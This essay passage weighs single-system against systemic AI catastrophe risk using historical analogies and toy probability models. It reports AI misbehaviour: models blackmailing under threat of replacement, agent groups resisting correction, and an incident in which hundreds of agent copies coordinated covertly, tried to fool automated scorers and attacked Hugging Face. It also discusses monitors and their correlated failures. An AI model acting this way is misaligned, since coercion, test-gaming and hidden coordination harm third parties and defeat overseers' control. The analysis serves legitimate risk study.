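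A single AI system could be more dangerous than any ruler because it can be copied and does not depend on followers, but it could also be easier to stop because it needs human infrastructure. The record of past rulers does not show which of these differences will matter more.

### How much depends on the comparison

An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on whether lessons about rulers carry over to AI. Suppose exactly one of the two kinds of AI catastrophe will happen, and evidence about AI itself, such as tests of current systems, gives a 50% chance that it will be the single-system kind. Suppose someone combines this estimate with the share of past catastrophes that depended on individuals, giving that share a weight of 0.2.

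If history has a weight of 0.2 and the historical share is 20%, the combined estimate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20%, or 44%. If historians revised that share to 80%, the combined estimate would rise by only 12 points, to 56%. If history had a weight of 0.8, the same revision would raise the estimate from 26% to 74%.

The weight depends on how closely AI systems resemble rulers, not on how much historians know about rulers. If a historian proved that the Second World War would not have happened without Hitler, that would change the historical share but not the weight. Because AI systems differ from rulers in basic ways, a weight near 0.2 seems more reasonable than one near 0.8, though nobody has a good method for choosing the figure.

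If historical evidence has a weight of 0.2 and the historical share could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, that evidence can change which risk ranks first only when the direct evidence is nearly balanced, with an estimate between 42.5% and 57.5%. Someone whose direct estimate is 70% would still rank single-system risk first, at 60%, even if the historical share were 20%, the value in this range that most favours structural explanations.

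Smaller AI incidents could help researchers decide how much weight to give the history of rulers. Many studies found that individual rulers had larger effects where fewer people could stop them. If replacing one AI system with another also changed results most where the system had the most freedom to act, that would be a reason to give this history more weight.

### How competition can cause a single-system disaster

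Both the argument and the 50% estimate assume that every catastrophe belongs to one category. If ten developers are competing and each has an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that causes a catastrophe, the chance that none of them does is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance that at least one does is therefore about 40%, compared with 5% for a single developer.

Any catastrophe in this example would begin with one system that had the wrong aims, but most of the risk comes from the number of developers. Competition could also make each developer less careful. If each of the ten had a 2% chance of releasing a catastrophic system without a race, the chance that at least one did would be about 18%. Ending the race would therefore remove about 22 of the 40 percentage points of risk, while giving every system the right aims would remove all 40. These two figures add up to more than the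 total risk, so they cannot be shares of it.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, makes a similar point in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*. Eliezer Yudkowsky is known for warning that a single superintelligent system could kill everyone, but Krueger observes that even Yudkowsky's stories are "steeped in structural risk", because the teams in them race one another and find excuses for neglecting safety.

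*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, explains how competition could give one AI system great power without any struggle. It imagines two investment firms with equally good AI systems for trading shares. One firm has staff check every recommendation before acting on it, and the other follows its system blindly. Once the systems reliably outperform human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can trade much faster. Businesses want the best system they can afford, so a system capable of threatening humanity would probably already be running much of the economy.

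The example works only if the systems are as reliable as MIRI assumes. Until they are, a firm that checks its trades may avoid losses that ruin its competitor. But if MIRI is right, firms would remove human checks to stay competitive, and a single system with the wrong aims could then exploit the lack of checks.

MIRI also doubts that people would switch such a system off. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would be costly and dangerous, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary dimming of lights. The case is weak evidence about an emergency, because honouring an inventor is a poor reason to risk lives. In 2020 many governments closed large parts of their economies within weeks to slow a new virus. But they acted after people had started dying, and a hidden danger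 inside a useful system might give them less warning.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also treat misaligned systems, human misuse, organisational failure and competition as causes that can interact in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They warn that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not support the whole sequence. My invented 40% skips several steps. For example, it assumes that nobody stops a dangerous system after its release.

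### What happens when systems fail together

The 40% also depends on the developers' failures being independent. But developers may train their systems on much the same text, use similar methods or rely on the same suppliers. If all ten systems shared every flaw, either all would fail or none would, and the chance of at least one failure would be 5%.

Correlation therefore makes a failure less likely but potentially much worse. If the ten systems fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is about one in ten trillion, so people could almost certainly use a working system to detect or resist any that failed. If the systems share every flaw, they all fail together and none is left to help.

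A mixed case is more realistic. Suppose there is a 3% chance of a flaw that makes all ten systems fail, and each system also has a separate 2% chance of failing on its own. Each developer's total risk is still about 5%. The chance of at least one failure is about 21%, and the chance that all ten fail at once is 3%. Whether this is better or worse than the independent case depends on how much more harm ten simultaneous failures would do than one.

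*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) gives a reason to expect models from different developers to share flaws. In experiments with simulated companies, language models from several developers resorted to blackmail when they faced conflicting goals or the threat of replacement. Sornette and colleagues argue that the models had learned from laws, treaties, negotiations and other human writing that people often use an advantage over others to coerce them. On this view, blackmail is an extreme form of ordinary bargaining, and training can make it rarer but cannot reliably remove it.

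They may be too pessimistic about training, since a habit that training makes rare enough might never cause a catastrophe. But their explanation is structural in the sense that any company training a model on human writing would run into the same problem. It still predicts that individual systems will do harm, so a structural explanation of why systems misbehave gives no reason to expect less risk from individual systems.

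### Replacing a system with its copy

Copies of an AI system are the extreme case of correlation, and Jones and Olken's point about similar successors applies to them. If an operator deletes one copy of even a very powerful system and an identical copy takes over its work, almost nothing changes. An observer might wrongly conclude that the system had little influence.

To find out whether a system matters, researchers need to compare it with a system that has different aims. Whether a process looks agent-agnostic, in Critch's sense, also depends on which replacement they choose. Suppose a thousand copies of one system are taking over a company's computers. If the takeover continues when the operator swaps one copy for another, the process looks agent-agnostic. But if the same takeover stops when the operator replaces every copy with a different company's model, it depended on the original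 system.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation thinks an AI system could be dangerous if certain situations led it to misbehave, even without the constant hidden aim that many accounts of AI takeover assume. When one copy of the system starts misbehaving in a shared situation, the others are likely to follow, because they would respond to that situation in the same way. A large group of copies could therefore change its behaviour suddenly without having planned to.

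Groups can also be less safe than their members. Anderson cites research showing that a group of agents can fail to accept correction even when each agent accepts it, and a study by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the underlying model did alone. If this is common, developers could test every system separately, find nothing wrong, and still face a systemic risk.

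### Seven hundred agents or one system

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to say whether one system or many caused an event. OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of tens of thousands of AI agents, each a copy of a language model that could use software to carry out a task. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but some found a way to leave messages for one another.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records over six days, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had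 tests with no legitimate solution and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how it worked.

There are good reasons to count the agents separately. OpenAI had started each one individually, and many had different tests. They sometimes got in one another's way. One complained that somebody had overwritten shared files after it had asked the others to wait, and another accidentally posted a message under a different agent's name. Some later began signing messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. At least one agent concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it.

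There are also good reasons to treat the agents as one system. About 95% of those in the attack were copies of a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the others. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," though it still had a very large budget.

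The answer therefore depends on whether we count the agents, of which there were about 700, the two models, or what was, for much of that week, something like one organisation. Asking the agents would not settle the matter. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* describes research by Douglas and colleagues in which language models could identify with a single running copy, a persona, the underlying model or a whole family of models, and easily changed their answer with the context.

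The incident fits the category of single-system risk well, since that category includes copies of one system pursuing unintended aims. It also has the main features of systemic risk, because the attack grew out of the agents' interaction and no agent controlled all of it. Anderson suggests that contact with the group may have made each agent behave worse, or that the group may have been an agent in its own right, with worse aims than its members. He cautions that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have had less influence on them than it seems.

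### Whether any agent was indispensable

The incident is also a small test of the great-man position. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same test and a much larger budget. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls this successor "the new boss". Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work traceable to it.

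Other evidence suggests that the leading agents were replaceable, though someone writing the history of the board might make this agent the hero. The successor was not one of the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. Different agents had set up another message board about five hours before the main one. After OpenAI erased an earlier board on 6 July, agents had started new ones by 8 July. Two agents seem to have independently invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, much as Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus.

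Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents suddenly stopped running, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity then fell sharply. Because so many ordinary agents stopped at the same time, nobody can tell how much of the fall came from losing the coordinators. A better test of whether they were indispensable would have stopped only the coordinators and checked whether other agents took their place.

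It is harder to say whether the research model was replaceable. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol joined too, which is some evidence that another model would have behaved similarly. But both models came from OpenAI and may have had similar training, so this is weak evidence of how another company's model would have behaved.

The circumstances also mattered. The tests' designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tests are impossible to solve as intended, which gave many agents a reason to look for ways to cheat. According to Anderson, OpenAI had also switched off its usual monitoring for these tests. The same model might not have carried out the attack under better supervision, and a more honest model might have reported that its test was impossible. If either change alone would have prevented the attack, the model and the circumstances were both necessary causes.

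The details of the agents' reasoning are less certain than the number of agents involved. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on other AI agents to read most of them. These reviewing agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they often accepted the explanations in the records too readily. The incident was also far from a catastrophe. It cannot show which kind of risk is larger, but it shows that one event can belong to both categories.

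### What each historical position implies

If the great-man position were right, it would apply most directly to the people who control AI, such as presidents, generals and the heads of AI companies, because extending a finding about past leaders to them requires no comparison between people and machines. The position would then be a reason to worry more about who holds these positions of power and about AI-enabled coups, which are neither single-system nor systemic risks.

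The great-man position would imply much less about the two remaining categories. With a direct estimate of 50% and a weight of 0.2 on history, single-system risk would come out slightly ahead, at 56%. Even this small change may be too large, because learning that individuals matter tells us how much results differ between them, not how bad the average result is. A reckless leader could then do more harm than we would otherwise expect, but a careful one could also prevent more. If half of all company heads would accept an 8% risk of releasing a catastrophic system and the other half would accept 2%, the average is 5%, the same as if all of them accepted 5%.

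Under the structural position, systemic risk would rank ahead, also by 56% to 44%. Single-system risk could have a smaller share of the total without being smaller than we thought. Suppose we put each kind of catastrophe at 4%, then learn that rivalry is more dangerous than we had assumed and raise the systemic figure to 8%. The single-system share falls from a half to a third, but the single-system risk is still 4%.

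If the structural position is right, the risk from AI systems with the wrong aims might be higher, because competition could push every company to release systems too early. It would also mean that replacing a reckless company head with a cautious one would achieve little.

Accepting a structural view of history would justify a lower estimate of the risk from a single AI system only if that view showed that no single agent could redirect events, whatever its abilities. The historical arguments do not show this. They mostly concern rulers who depended on other people or whose rivals would have acted as they did. An AI system that needed few human helpers would not be limited by such dependence, and rival systems that would have done the same harm would increase the danger to people.

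If individuals matter only under certain conditions, the ranking of AI risks depends on the circumstances. An AI system's effect would depend on how much discretion people give it, how far its actions spread, and how differently the system likely to be used in its place would behave. Single-system risk would rank first where one system runs many important services and few people can overrule it. Systemic risk would rank first where many systems of similar power compete and people still check each one's decisions, as in an arms race between states with loyal AI advisers.

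The ranking could therefore change over time. Suppose a company lets its AI system recommend purchases, then make them, and finally manage its suppliers and bank accounts. The system's aims might stay the same, but its discretion and reach grow at every stage. If MIRI is right about the two investment firms, competition drives this change, so a world that starts with mainly systemic risk could come to face more risk from single systems.

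### From ranking to prevention

The larger risk is not always the one to work on first. Suppose the single-system risk is 6% and the systemic risk is 4%. One programme would cut the single-system risk by a twentieth, or 0.3 percentage points. If the same money could cut the systemic risk by a fifth, or 0.8 points, it would be better spent there.

The historical positions are probably more useful for judging which measures would work than for ranking the risks. If the great-man position is right, the heads of AI projects should be chosen carefully and limits placed on what any one of them can do. Persuading a single company head to be cautious could also achieve a lot. If the structural position is right, the effort should go into rules that bind all competitors at once. These judgements do not require comparing AI systems with rulers, because the measures are aimed at people and institutions.

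If individuals matter only under certain conditions, governments and companies can change those conditions. They can limit which systems an AI agent may use and how many copies may run without supervision, and they can require a person's approval for certain decisions. These measures would reduce the harm from a system with the wrong aims and slow a dangerous interaction between systems. But they would also slow companies down, so a company is unlikely to keep them for long unless its competitors do too.

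Making systems pursue the aims their developers intend is worthwhile under all three positions, though it would not by itself stop an arms race. Slowing a race can reduce both kinds of risk. In the example with ten developers, ending the race lowered the chance of a single-system disaster from 40% to 18% without any new discovery about how to control a system's aims. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that any measure that blocks one route to a catastrophe may reduce the total risk by less than it reduces the risk from that route, if other routes remain open.

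The choice of label can also affect prevention. In a comment on Krueger's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that calling a problem "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still thought the term often described reality better. A structural cause doesn't have to excuse anyone. If competition gives every company a reason to neglect safety, a law that makes each one pay for the harm it causes would change all their incentives.

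A company might use one copy of its best model to monitor the others, but whatever leads those copies to misbehave may also affect the monitor. Anderson recommends using a different model as the monitor, preferably from a different family. Suppose a worker misbehaves in 1% of tasks, and a monitor whose failures are unrelated to the worker's misses 10% of those cases. Harm then gets through in one task in a thousand. If the monitor always fails when the worker does, harm gets through in one task in a hundred, the same as with no monitor.
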